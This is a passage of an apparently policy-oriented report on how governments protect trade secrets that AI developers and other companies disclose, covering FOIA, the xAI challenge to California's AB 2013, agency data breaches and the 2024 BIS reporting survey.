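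*Argus Leader* left open whether information loses its protection when the government has promised nothing, because the Agriculture Department had promised the stores privacy. Under the Justice Department's 2019 guidance, which does not bind courts, the way an agency has handled similar records can sometimes imply a promise. If the agency gave no sign either way, the information is generally still considered confidential, but an agency's advance announcement that it will publish the information removes the protection. A developer would be wise to get the promise in writing, and an agency that wants to publish some items should list them on the form.

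Harm to the company can still matter under a separate FOIA rule. Since 2016, an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest protected by a FOIA exemption, or if another law prohibits release. In 2022, the federal appeals court in New York held that the interests Exemption 4 protects are the company's commercial or financial interests. A newspaper can therefore ask how releasing an old computing figure would harm the company, though the answer may not matter if the Trade Secrets Act already prohibits release.

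Under a 2001 regulation on public access to documents, the European Commission and other EU institutions must refuse to release a document if doing so would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A researcher who wanted the report on the password incident could therefore argue that the public needs to know about it, an argument that an American judge applying Exemption 4 would not weigh. EU courts demand specific reasons, and the argument rarely succeeds. The AI Act separately requires officials to protect trade secrets. The 2001 regulation applies only to EU institutions, so a national authority holding the same report would follow its own country's rules.

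### Where the protection stops

These rules cover release to the public, but agencies can still share the developer's report within government. The Commerce Department can lawfully send it to an intelligence agency or the Department of Energy for official purposes. The Trade Secrets Act binds staff there too, but someone could steal or lose each extra copy.

FOIA's exemptions do not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. A committee can demand the report, and a member could then reveal a training method from it at a hearing, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say in their legislative work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing and placed the rest in its record. The Supreme Court later held that he could not be questioned about it.

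Customers who sued the developer over the password incident could also ask a judge to order production of the report, since American law recognizes no absolute privilege for trade secrets. Judges usually limit who may see such material. A copy that the Commerce Department lawfully sends to a state attorney general comes under that state's confidentiality and public-records laws, while the federal Trade Secrets Act binds only federal officials.

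The rules also don't stop the agency from using the report against the company that wrote it. Officials who read about the password incident could open an investigation, bring a case and describe what happened in a public complaint. Congress or a state can prohibit this use by law, but neither Exemption 4 nor the Trade Secrets Act does.

### When the legislature itself orders publication

A legislature can avoid this process by making companies publish the information themselves. The Trade Secrets Act then does not apply, and there is no government record to exempt from disclosure. Companies still have the Constitution's protections, chiefly the Fifth Amendment's rule that the government may not take private property for public use without fair compensation.

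The Supreme Court decided in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property protected by the Takings Clause. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get its pesticides approved, and it objected when a new law let the agency disclose the data and use them to assess competitors' products. The outcome depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Before October 1972, no statute promised to keep the data confidential, and the Court held that the Trade Secrets Act was not such a promise, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. From then until the end of September 1978, the pesticide law expressly protected data that a company marked as trade secrets, so using or disclosing those data could be a taking. After that, Monsanto submitted data knowing the new terms, so any use or disclosure those terms allowed was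 not a taking.

Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not stop the agency, but it could claim compensation. The decision gives governments a reason to be careful about promising confidentiality. By the same logic, a state that shields AI reports today could make next year's reports public, but might have to pay for disclosing the ones it already holds. The decision also means that a clear warning before filing can defeat a claim for compensation.

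In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), by contrast, a federal appeals court in Boston sided with the companies. It blocked a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to list the additives in each brand, in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists where that could reduce health risks. The judges in the majority disagreed on the reasons. The lead opinion found that publication would destroy the value of recipes the companies had spent heavily to develop and guard, and that the state had shown little evidence that brand-by-brand lists would improve anyone's health.

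Massachusetts had argued, with *Monsanto* in mind, that companies accepted the terms by selling in the state. The Supreme Court later weakened that argument in a 2015 case about raisins. It described *Monsanto* as a case about permission to sell a hazardous product, and held that ordinary selling is not a special favor for which the government can demand something in return. How far states can make AI developers publish information may depend a good deal on whether an AI model is more like a hazardous product, such as a pesticide, or an ordinary one, such as raisins.

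### xAI's case against California

California's AB 2013, a 2024 law in force since January 2026, gave judges an occasion to consider the question. It requires a company that offers generative AI to Californians to post on its website a "high-level summary" of the data it used for training. The law's text, as reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), lists twelve topics, among them the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether the developer bought them, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned them and when it first used them. The law covers systems released since January 2022. It has no exception for trade secrets, as Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, although California's and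 New York's laws on catastrophic risk have one.

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. In xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers argue that developers compete by finding good data that rivals are not using, so that a description of the data is a roadmap for copying the model. They claim that the law takes xAI's trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague to obey safely. They also argue that vagueness makes developers disclose too much, to be on the safe side.

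The takings claim had two versions. One treats the law as an outright seizure, like building a road across someone's land. Hattingh knows of no case in which this argument has succeeded for a trade secret, and doubts that a summary would reveal one. A developer with a new way to filter data could state that it filters its data without describing the method. The other version applies the usual balancing test, which weighs the economic loss, the purpose of the law and what the owner could reasonably expect. Hattingh thinks xAI could not have expected a new industry to stay unregulated. But two points in the analysis favor xAI. A company cannot now opt out of the rule for models it released in 2022, and reporting to a regulator might serve some of the public's interest without public disclosure.

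Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on March 4, 2026. He accepted that datasets and details about them could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had relied on "generalized, abstract pleading" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. The complaint did not allege that xAI's own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, requires a company to identify a trade secret precisely enough to distinguish it from common knowledge in the field.

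That demand is awkward for a company trying to keep a secret, though judges often let parties file such details under seal. The demand also means the ruling does not settle whether AB 2013 takes anyone's property. A developer would have a stronger case if it identified a specific dataset, showed what it cost and proved that rivals lacked it.

xAI came closer on free speech. The judge classed AB 2013 as a law that makes a company speak directly to the public, as opposed to one that makes it report to the government, and Ninth Circuit precedent generally subjects the direct kind to the strictest review unless the speech is commercial. He found that it probably was commercial, because buyers could use the information to choose between models. The state therefore had to show only that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He thought it "strains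 credulity" to claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from such a summary. He still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point with more evidence, which was too little for an order suspending the law.

xAI's vagueness claim did worse. The law lists twelve topics after the words "high-level summary", and xAI had used "dataset", a word it called unclear, without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

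xAI appealed. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief it filed in July in support of California, which argues that accurate facts about commercial products deserve a more relaxed review than the one Judge Bernal used. In its reply, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect, Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, when Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. It had not ruled by November 28. Meanwhile the trial court has paused its proceedings and the duty to publish stays in force.

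### What the companies posted

The three companies' summaries show how much of the alleged roadmap is public so far. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. It lists broad sources, such as public data, data from partners, users' content and synthetic data, and gives the total as "trillions of tokens". According to the summary, OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021.

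Anthropic's summary is longer and covers the topics one by one. Unlike OpenAI's, it discloses that a general-purpose web crawler gathers the public data. Neither company names a single dataset, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), and the law firm expects other developers to copy them. xAI posted its own summary the day after it sued and said the summary revealed no trade secrets. It also lists only broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material.

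Johnston makes the sharpest criticism in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, which treats all three summaries as vague and Anthropic's as possibly the best. Anthropic describes its datasets as "billions of tokens", which Johnston says is too low by a factor of ten thousand to a million. The only figure Johnston offers in support, 15 trillion tokens for a 2024 Meta model, fits the low end of that range. Anthropic refers readers to its model documentation for the dates when it collected public data, but Johnston found no such dates in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7. The summary also omits the date of first use, which AB 2013 explicitly requires and OpenAI supplied. A detector Johnston used classed the summary's text as entirely AI-written. As an outsider, Johnston could not check the summary against Anthropic's records.

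The summaries are weak evidence about confidentiality. AB 2013 offers no way to send a sensitive answer to officials alone, so the companies protected themselves by being general, and nobody can tell what they would have disclosed privately. The summaries could also be vague because the law does not define how detailed a high-level summary must be, or because the state had not yet enforced it as of January 2026 (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

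The same company can be more specific when a regulator prescribes the form. For GPT-6 Astra, Californians get the five paragraphs, but in September 2026 OpenAI also posted a separate summary under the EU's AI Act, following a European Commission template. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has its own version number and date, and covers the types and quantities of data used to train the model and its later releases.

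## How often do governments leak company secrets, and do companies then report less?

Legal protections have not stopped government agencies from losing company information through hacking, clerical errors and theft by employees. The known cases are a minimum, because an agency may take years to notice a break-in and has little reason to publicize a small error.

### Break-ins

In 2016 hackers got into EDGAR, the system through which companies file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies can send a test file first to check that EDGAR will accept a filing, and some put their real, unpublished earnings in the test. According to the SEC (2019), a Ukrainian hacker got around the login controls and passed test files to traders, who traded ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October and made at least $4.1 million. In an example from the Justice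 Department's indictment, a company uploaded a test file at 3:32 p.m. The group had a copy six minutes later, and one member bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares before it published its news at 4:02. These are allegations, though two of the traders and a company one of them controlled later settled, according to the SEC's *Three Traders Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case* (2020).

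US exchanges listed about 4,300 domestic companies at the time. If each announced its results twice in those six months, the traders had advance news of just under 2 percent of the announcements. That estimate covers only one system over six months, and the thieves could take only what companies had chosen to upload. Still, it suggests that the 1 percent chance of exposure in the earlier examples is plausible.

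The SEC had not needed the stolen earnings, since a test with invented figures would have worked just as well, so companies could protect themselves without telling the agency any less. The SEC also delayed collecting some sensitive data. It had planned to make investment funds report their holdings every month, and most of those monthly reports would have been confidential. In December 2017, three months after it disclosed the intrusion, it postponed the filings by nine months and told large funds to keep the data in their own records, available to its inspectors on request, according to the SEC's *Investment Company Reporting Modernization*.

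The SEC's *Amendments to the Timing Requirements for Filing Reports on Form N-PORT* (2019) then gave funds until 60 days after the end of each quarter to file, instead of 30 days after the end of each month. A fund's January holdings would reach the agency about 120 days after the month ended, when they were much less useful to a thief. The delay also made them less useful to the SEC, as the agency had acknowledged in 2016 that it would. Funds still had to have each month's figures ready within 30 days in case the agency wanted them sooner. The SEC voted in 2024 to go back to monthly filing, but then postponed the change.

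In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new drugs for the EU, disclosed that hackers had broken in. Pfizer and BioNTech, and later Moderna, announced that the hackers had reached documents about their COVID-19 vaccines (Mezher 2021, *Cyberattack*). In January 2021, some of the material appeared online, including internal emails about how the agency was evaluating the vaccines. EMA found that the thieves had altered some of the emails before publishing them, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. The thieves probably cared more about public opinion than about selling a formula to a rival.

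Secrecy rules make altered documents harder to rebut. A company can prove a passage is false by publishing the original, but the original may contain the secret it was trying to protect. If someone altered a stolen AI incident report to make a model look more dangerous, the model's developer would face the same choice.

In 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, read the official and personal mailboxes of US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department later asked AI developers for reports. The group used a stolen Microsoft key for signing the digital passes that let users into their email. Because of a second flaw, the key opened almost any account on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) blames Microsoft for a series of avoidable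 errors and notes that the company still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

The Board believed the hackers' purpose was espionage. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and would also have taken any company secrets in the mailboxes they opened. The State Department noticed first because it paid extra for a log that showed when somebody read a mailbox. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs to everyone at no extra charge. An agency that relies on email can therefore leak a company's report because of a fault in someone else's software. Trade groups objected when the Commerce Department proposed to collect AI reports by email.

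In January 2024 hackers broke into a device that gave remote access to a system at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that advises others on computer security. Chemical plants had used the system to report their most dangerous chemicals, how they stored them, where their security was weak and how they planned to improve it. This information would help a terrorist more than a competitor. CISA (2024) reports that the hackers ran commands on the device over two days, but its investigators found no sign that they had gone beyond the device or taken any data. The files were encrypted, and the hackers could not reach the keys.

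CISA notified the companies on June 20, almost five months after it detected the break-in. It had to warn everyone who had submitted information since 2007, even though Congress had let the program's legal authority expire in July 2023. A company that stopped reporting that summer still had 16 years of its security plans in the system the following January. An AI agency that kept old reports would create the same risk, at least for secrets that stay valuable that long.

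### People with access

Officials can also release secrets by mistake. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission tried to block the grocery chain Whole Foods from buying its rival Wild Oats, and filed a court document with passages blacked out. Readers found they could copy the hidden text, which described plans to close 30 or more Wild Oats stores and how Whole Foods negotiated with suppliers. Companies make similar mistakes. In 2023, during another of the Commission's cases, unpublished plans for Microsoft's Xbox appeared on a court website. Microsoft had supplied the unredacted files itself.

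Other employees have deliberately taken records they were allowed to see. In 2023 an employee of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, forwarded confidential information about dozens of financial companies to a personal email address, along with records on about 256,000 consumers' accounts. The Bureau's inspector general later found that the Bureau did not properly limit access to such information and had no set process for telling companies about a breach. SIFMA (2025), the securities industry's trade group, and three other groups cited these findings in a letter to the Treasury.

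A chemist at the US Food and Drug Administration went further and used the agency's internal records of drug applications to trade drug companies' shares. He gained more than $3.7 million, including losses he avoided, before his arrest in 2011. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years in prison. He used only his own login, and he made almost as much as the SEC accused the whole EDGAR group of making.

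AI laboratories also worry that evaluators will take what they learn to a rival. The nearest documented case comes from banking. In 2014 an examiner left the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for Goldman Sachs, where he received confidential documents from a former colleague at the Fed. Some concerned a Goldman client, a bank he had once supervised. Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, and Goldman paid New York's Department of Financial Services $50 million in 2015. The same department will receive AI incident reports from January 2027.

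The case came to light because the men had passed documents around. An evaluator who only remembered how a laboratory tested its models would leave no such evidence, so the lack of similar cases in AI is only weakly reassuring.

### Musk's team and his competitors' data

In 2025 the danger seemed to come from the top of the government. President Trump put Elon Musk in charge of the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), whose staff sought access to computer systems across the government. Musk also owned or ran companies that the same agencies regulated. According to Fortune (2025), labor unions sued to keep DOGE out of the Labor Department's systems, which they alleged held competitors' trade secrets and information about investigations of SpaceX and Tesla.

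Judge John Bates refused the unions' first request to block access in February, although he had concerns about the alleged conduct. He refused again in June because the unions had no evidence that DOGE staff would imminently misuse or publish the data, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Can Access Labor, Health Data as DC Judge Denies Block* (2025). In 2026 he ruled that the Labor Department and the Department of Health and Human Services had granted access in a way "inconsistent" with federal privacy laws. He did not decide the whole case because the two sides still disputed key facts, including whether the DOGE workers counted as employees of those departments, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* (2026). The privacy laws protect individuals, so the ruling did not establish the claim about competitors' secrets.

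A more specific allegation concerned the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions and had cases pending against Musk's companies. In April 2025 one of its IT staff told Congress that DOGE had entered the board's case system in March, and that he had seen about 10 gigabytes of data leave the network. According to WBHM's *Top House Democrat says DOGE data access at NLRB may be 'technological malfeasance'*, much of that data came from a system whose contents include proprietary data from competing companies.

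In April 2026, GAO, which does audits for Congress, published a review of access from April 16 to July 25, 2025. That period began two days after the employee's complaint, so the review could not settle what had happened in March. *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* reports that the Board's inspector general was still conducting a separate investigation after GAO's review came out.

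No court or inspector in these accounts established that Musk's companies received a competitor's secret, but the possibility alone may affect what a company reports. Musk also owned xAI at the time, so a rival AI developer could reasonably have asked who could open the files it sent to the federal government. The Trade Secrets Act would have offered limited reassurance, since it generally lets officials share files within the government.

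### Licensing in China

Foreign companies have long complained that regulators in China pass their secrets to Chinese rivals. To build a factory or sell a product there, a company may have to show detailed designs to outside experts, some of whom work for institutes or firms with an interest in the technology. After an investigation, the US Trade Representative concluded in 2018 that Chinese officials used licensing to pressure American companies into giving up technology. China denied this. Outsiders could check little of the evidence, because many companies would complain only anonymously, for fear of retaliation, and officials often made their demands in conversation.

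In a 2019 survey by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, 20 percent of members said they had felt compelled to transfer technology, up from 10 percent two years earlier. The question did not separate licensing reviews from other pressure, such as demands from a Chinese business partner. The survey also missed companies that had avoided disclosing their technology altogether by staying out of China.

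China has since forbidden officials and outside experts to disclose applicants' trade secrets, through a 2019 amendment to its licensing law. In a January 2020 trade agreement with the United States, it also promised to keep experts who compete with an applicant from seeing the applicant's information. An AI law that relies on outside evaluators could easily include the same ban on competitors, although the ban would not cover an evaluator who joins a competitor a year later.

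### Did companies report less?

American banks gave the clearest response to a leak in 2025, after hackers broke into the email system of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises more than 1,000 of them. Using an account with administrative control, the hackers could read messages in more than 100 staff accounts from May 2023 until February 2025, when Microsoft noticed unusual activity. They probably had access to about 148,000 emails. The OCC told Congress that these included highly sensitive information about banks' finances, used in examinations. The agency did not know at the time whether anyone had sold the data, according to American Banker's *OCC unsure if hacked bank data was sold on dark web*.

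Banks also send the OCC assessments of weak points in their own computer systems. The agency's first public notice, on February 26, 2025, mentioned no effect on the financial sector, and some banks learned how serious the break-in was only when Bloomberg reported it in April. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) then reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* that JPMorgan Chase and BNY had paused electronic sharing with the agency. Banking Dive, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Bank of America had done the same. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, but SIFMA and the other trade groups confirmed in their letter that banks had disconnected from the OCC and paused sending sensitive information. The groups complained that some examiners had kept asking for it through the old channels.

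Former OCC lawyers disagreed about what this meant. David Weber called it a "historic" defiance of the regulator, while Carleton Goss told Sagalow (2025) that the banks' position was not crazy, since they also owed confidentiality to other parties. Advisers suggested paper, flash drives or an encrypted platform instead of email.

The banks mostly changed how they sent information. OCC examiners working on site could still read the banks' records. The state offices that receive AI reports have no on-site staff who could do this.

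Citigroup did not pause sending information. Robertson and colleagues note that it was under tighter oversight than its peers because of an earlier OCC order. If that was why it continued, its case fits the idea that a company discloses more when withholding would have worse consequences for it. But a source told Banking Dive that Citigroup had not been in the habit of emailing classified information, in which case it had less reason to stop. Because either explanation is possible, this one case can't settle whether the idea is right.

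The trade groups also asked for permanent changes that would let banks keep sensitive data on their own systems, where examiners could read the files but have limited ability to copy or print them. They also wanted banks to be able to redact the names of suppliers, unfixed security flaws and details of weak controls. The documents supervisors took away, at least, would then be less specific.

That was a request, and the groups making it had other reasons to want lighter supervision. In the same letter they complained that banks received about 100 requests for information before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it, a quarter of which duplicated requests from other agencies. The breach gave them a new argument for less paperwork. The OCC has hired three outside security firms, whose work includes assessing its platform for receiving bank data, according to its *Cybersecurity and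 Financial System Resilience Report* (2026).

This evidence shows that companies will stop reporting after a leak, at least for a while, when they think the channel is unsafe. The news reports and the letter don't show how much banks sent before and after, or how detailed it was. Outsiders would struggle to find out because the reports are secret. They couldn't see, for example, that a report had shrunk from 40 pages to 12, and a company that had become vaguer would have no reason to announce it.

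Timing also makes it hard to tell whether leaks reduce reporting. Hackers could read the OCC's email for 21 months while banks went on reporting normally, because nobody had told them about the breach. Companies can react only once a leak becomes known, which may be long after it happens, and other things may have changed by then. The SEC altered its own deadlines after the EDGAR intrusion, so later filings from funds would reflect the new rule as well as any loss of trust. The chemical plants could not report less, because the program had already expired. The vaccine makers could hardly have told EMA less during the pandemic, since they needed its approval to sell in the EU.

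Regulators could measure the effect by comparing the OCC's banks with similar banks supervised by the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. For each group, they could check how long banks took to answer requests before and after April 2025, what share of requests they answered in full, and how often examiners had to ask again. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because a bank that read about the OCC's email might also become more careful about what it sent to the Fed.

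## What happened to reporting under the 2023 AI executive order?

The US government has required AI developers to answer a confidential questionnaire only once, in early 2024, and it has never published the answers. The requirement came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models powerful enough to pose a serious risk to national security or public health.

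The companies had to describe their training activities and plans, who held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from attackers. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and any fixes they had made. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total power. Section 4.2 also dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies.

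An executive order cannot by itself make a private company answer questions, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law that lets the President demand information to find out whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department therefore had to present questions about AI safety as questions about military supply. It argued, for example, that officials needed to know how developers tested their models because the military could not rely on unpredictable models when mistakes might kill people. Critics thought this stretched a law about wartime production too far.

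### One survey and an unfinished rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, sent out the mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. On September 11, it proposed a rule that would turn this single survey into regular reporting (Federal Register, 2024).

A company would have had to report if it planned, within six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or to obtain a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster needs about 100,000 H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. Running at 40 percent of its peak, it would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, and BIS planned to cover those models in a separate survey.

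BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the main thresholds, and noted that virtually no model then in use had needed 10^26 operations to train. Early reports would therefore have consisted largely of plans, which are hard for officials to check and valuable to competitors.

If a developer had decided in March 2025 to begin a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in August, it would have had to email BIS a notice of the plan by April 15. BIS would have replied with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. If the answers were incomplete, BIS would have sent them back with a 14-day deadline, as many times as necessary. The company would have had seven days to answer any requests for clarification. Officials could therefore have had a full account before training began.

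This procedure would also have left a record of how often companies' first answers were incomplete, a rare direct measure of disclosure quality. But it would have caught only visible gaps, such as a question left blank, and not a list of five hacking tests that should have had six.

### The secrecy clause

Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act protects information that the government obtains under that section if the President considers it confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment. Anyone who willfully publishes or discloses it faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

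For companies, this is simpler than FOIA's exemption for business information because they do not have to show that they customarily keep the information private. BIS went further and promised to treat everything companies submitted under the rule as confidential. Nobody would have had to decide which passages deserved protection, so overclaiming would not have been a problem. But BIS would have given a company's published statements the same protection as its most valuable training method.

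The clause's one exception lets the President release the information after determining that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security, energy production and space, so a president could use the exception quite widely. If a developer reported that its model could shut down power stations, for example, the President might decide that electricity companies needed the details. The clause does not require officials to warn the developer first. There is no public sign that any president has used the exception to release an AI company's answers.

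The clause also does little to reassure a company worried about how many officials will read its report. BIS runs its industry surveys at the request of other agencies, including the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA, so sharing is part of the surveys' purpose.

A company that willfully refuses to answer faces the same maximum punishment as an official who leaks. A general sentencing law raises the possible fine for a company to $200,000, or to twice its gain from the offense, though that gain would be hard to calculate if the secret never got out. In the earlier example, a developer expected to lose $5 million by fully reporting a $500 million training method, and had a 10 percent chance of being caught if it left the method out. A $200,000 fine would add only $20,000 to the expected cost of leaving it out. The threat of prison for the person who signs the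 answers is probably a much stronger deterrent.

### What industry and its critics asked for

In October 2024, three business groups raised with BIS the risk that someone could obtain the reports through FOIA. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA, and the Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), represent technology companies, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) represents business in general. CCIA wanted the rule to state explicitly that the reports were exempt, the Chamber asked for an exemption, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether there would be one.

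An explicit statement in a BIS rule would have shown companies how the department read section 705(d), but it would not have bound a judge. It would also have added less because BIS had already promised confidentiality in its proposal, which would have strengthened a company's claim to the exemption for business information.

The technology groups also objected to sending reports by email. SIIA warned that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a second email offers little protection once an intruder can read the inbox. It suggested using an online portal and keeping the reports in an isolated system from which they would be hard to copy. Commerce had reason to take this seriously because hackers had read Secretary Gina Raimondo's email the year before. The proposed rule required email only for the short quarterly notices and left BIS to choose a method for the detailed answers.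 But a thief could have learned from a notice alone that a company planned to train a very large model within six months.

The groups thought BIS had underestimated the work. BIS expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each for 15 companies. That was the least BIS expected per company, though the Chamber described it as the most, because the same total split among five companies would be 1,000 hours each. CCIA and SIIA suggested reporting once or twice a year, while the Chamber wanted annual reports. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer follow-up questions. Less frequent reports or slower answers would have given officials less timely information. With 60 days, the developer in the example could still have answered before its August run, but with annual reporting officials might have learned about the run only after it ended.

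CCIA and SIIA also wanted data minimization, the practice of collecting only what an agency needs. SIIA argued that a very broad questionnaire might produce so much material that the responses would be less useful to BIS. Collecting less also limits what a thief could steal. But it is hard to decide what officials need, because the testing method a company most wants to leave out may be necessary to interpret its scores.

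The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, supported the rule but wanted BIS to collect more. Its submission, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), asked for the raw data from red-teaming, the testing method, and profiles of the testers without their names. Companies often report only an average, which can hide a rare but dangerous result. If a model gave useless advice about making a pathogen in 99 attempts and a workable recipe in the hundredth, an average score would make it look almost harmless.

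Chaudhry also proposed ways for officials to check what companies told them. Employees could report in confidence if they thought their company had misrepresented their findings, and a national registry of large groups of AI chips would let officials compare a company's account with its hardware. Both measures would make officials more likely to catch omissions, which could improve reports even if the risk of a leak stayed the same. Chaudhry also wanted companies to report unexpected abilities within a week of finding them.

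None of the three business groups told BIS that its members would report less without better protection. CCIA wrote only that the measures would build trust between BIS and the private sector. The groups had reason to want a lighter rule whether or not their members feared leaks, so their letters are better evidence of companies' concerns than of how companies would have acted.

### What became of the answers

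President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had made the rule final. This ended the plan for quarterly reports. The government could still send such surveys under the Defense Production Act for as long as Congress kept renewing it. The answers BIS already held also remained confidential, because section 705(d) of the act is a statute and a president cannot cancel it by executive order.

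Little is known about those answers. In its September 2024 proposal, BIS described how the new rule would apply to companies that had already completed the survey, so it must have received some responses. It did not publish the number of responses, the companies' names, or any finding about how complete the answers were, and it has not published totals or averages. With 15 companies at most, even an average could reveal a lot, since a company could use its own figure to narrow down its rivals'.

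SIIA's letter criticized the benchmarks that the survey collected to measure general performance as imperfect and possible to game. It also suggested giving companies room to explain how outside evaluators fit into their decisions, and argued that asking about a "pause" in development was often less useful than asking whether the right safeguards were in place. Some of the survey's questions therefore seem to have allowed little explanation, so a vague answer might reflect the form as much as any wish to hide something.

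The letter also suggests that the computing figures may not have been comparable. Several leading developers agreed on common principles for counting training operations only after BIS had sent the survey. One recurring calculation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The proposed rule would have counted it as two operations, but a company could also count it as one, so two honest companies could have reported different figures for identical runs. A run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations under the first method would be 0.8 × 10^26 under the second, which is below the reporting threshold.

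Even someone who obtained the survey answers would have trouble judging how confidentiality affected them, because BIS ran the survey only once, under one set of protections. But companies have since published more about models they were only planning in early 2024. An inspector general could compare those descriptions with what the companies told BIS and publish the number of major omissions without revealing any secrets.

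### Chipmakers and their customers

The nearest comparison is a 2021 questionnaire from the same department under the same secretary. A shortage of computer chips was halting car production, and officials did not know whether chips were really scarce or buyers were hoarding them. On September 24, BIS asked companies throughout the supply chain to respond by November 8. It asked chipmakers about their sales, inventories, unfilled orders and delivery times, as well as the three largest customers for each product and each customer's share of that product's sales.

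Answering was voluntary, and companies could file a confidential version alongside a public one. But Raimondo told reporters that she would prefer not to do anything compulsory, and that companies that did not comply would "leave me no choice". Officials later said that whether they used compulsion would depend on how many companies responded and how good their information was.

Chipmakers most disliked the questions about customers. A buyer who learned that a manufacturer had full warehouses could press for a lower price. Asian manufacturers also worried that the details might reach American competitors such as Intel, which was trying to win the same customers. The South Korean government raised its companies' concerns with Washington.

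The large chipmakers answered by the deadline but left out much of the information they considered most sensitive. Taiwan's TSMC, the biggest contract manufacturer, said it had disclosed no customer-specific data. According to South Korean press reports, Samsung and SK Hynix also left out customer details and gave some figures by broad category. Commerce received more than 150 responses and did not publicly force anyone to supply the missing information.

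This fits the idea that companies weigh each item separately. But companies also had reasons other than fear of a leak to withhold customers' names. Chipmakers promise their customers secrecy by contract, and a foreign company may resist any demand from the US government. The episode also does not show what would have happened under a compulsory order, with section 705(d) protecting the answers.

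The exercise was still useful despite the omissions. In January 2022, Commerce reported that the typical chip buyer's inventory had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021, which was strong evidence against hoarding. Commerce could work this out without customers' names. Officials who received an AI company's hacking score without the testing method would find it harder to draw conclusions.

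### Voluntary access in 2026

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites developers to let federal agencies use a new model before release, whereas the 2023 order required written reports. Officials who test for a dangerous ability themselves don't have to rely on the company to report it. But companies can still keep their best testing methods private, so officials might measure the 15 percent success rate from the earlier example when the developer's own staff can reach 60 percent.

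According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. These agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for telling the public about the tests.

The new order offers companies confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual-property protections, including limits on how the government may use what it receives. But the order, as published in the Federal Register, ends with a standard clause denying anyone a right to enforce it in court. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that the specific terms still had to be worked out. Section 705(d) would not apply because it covers only information obtained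 under Section 705, so a developer would have to rely on a signed agreement and on general laws such as the Trade Secrets Act.

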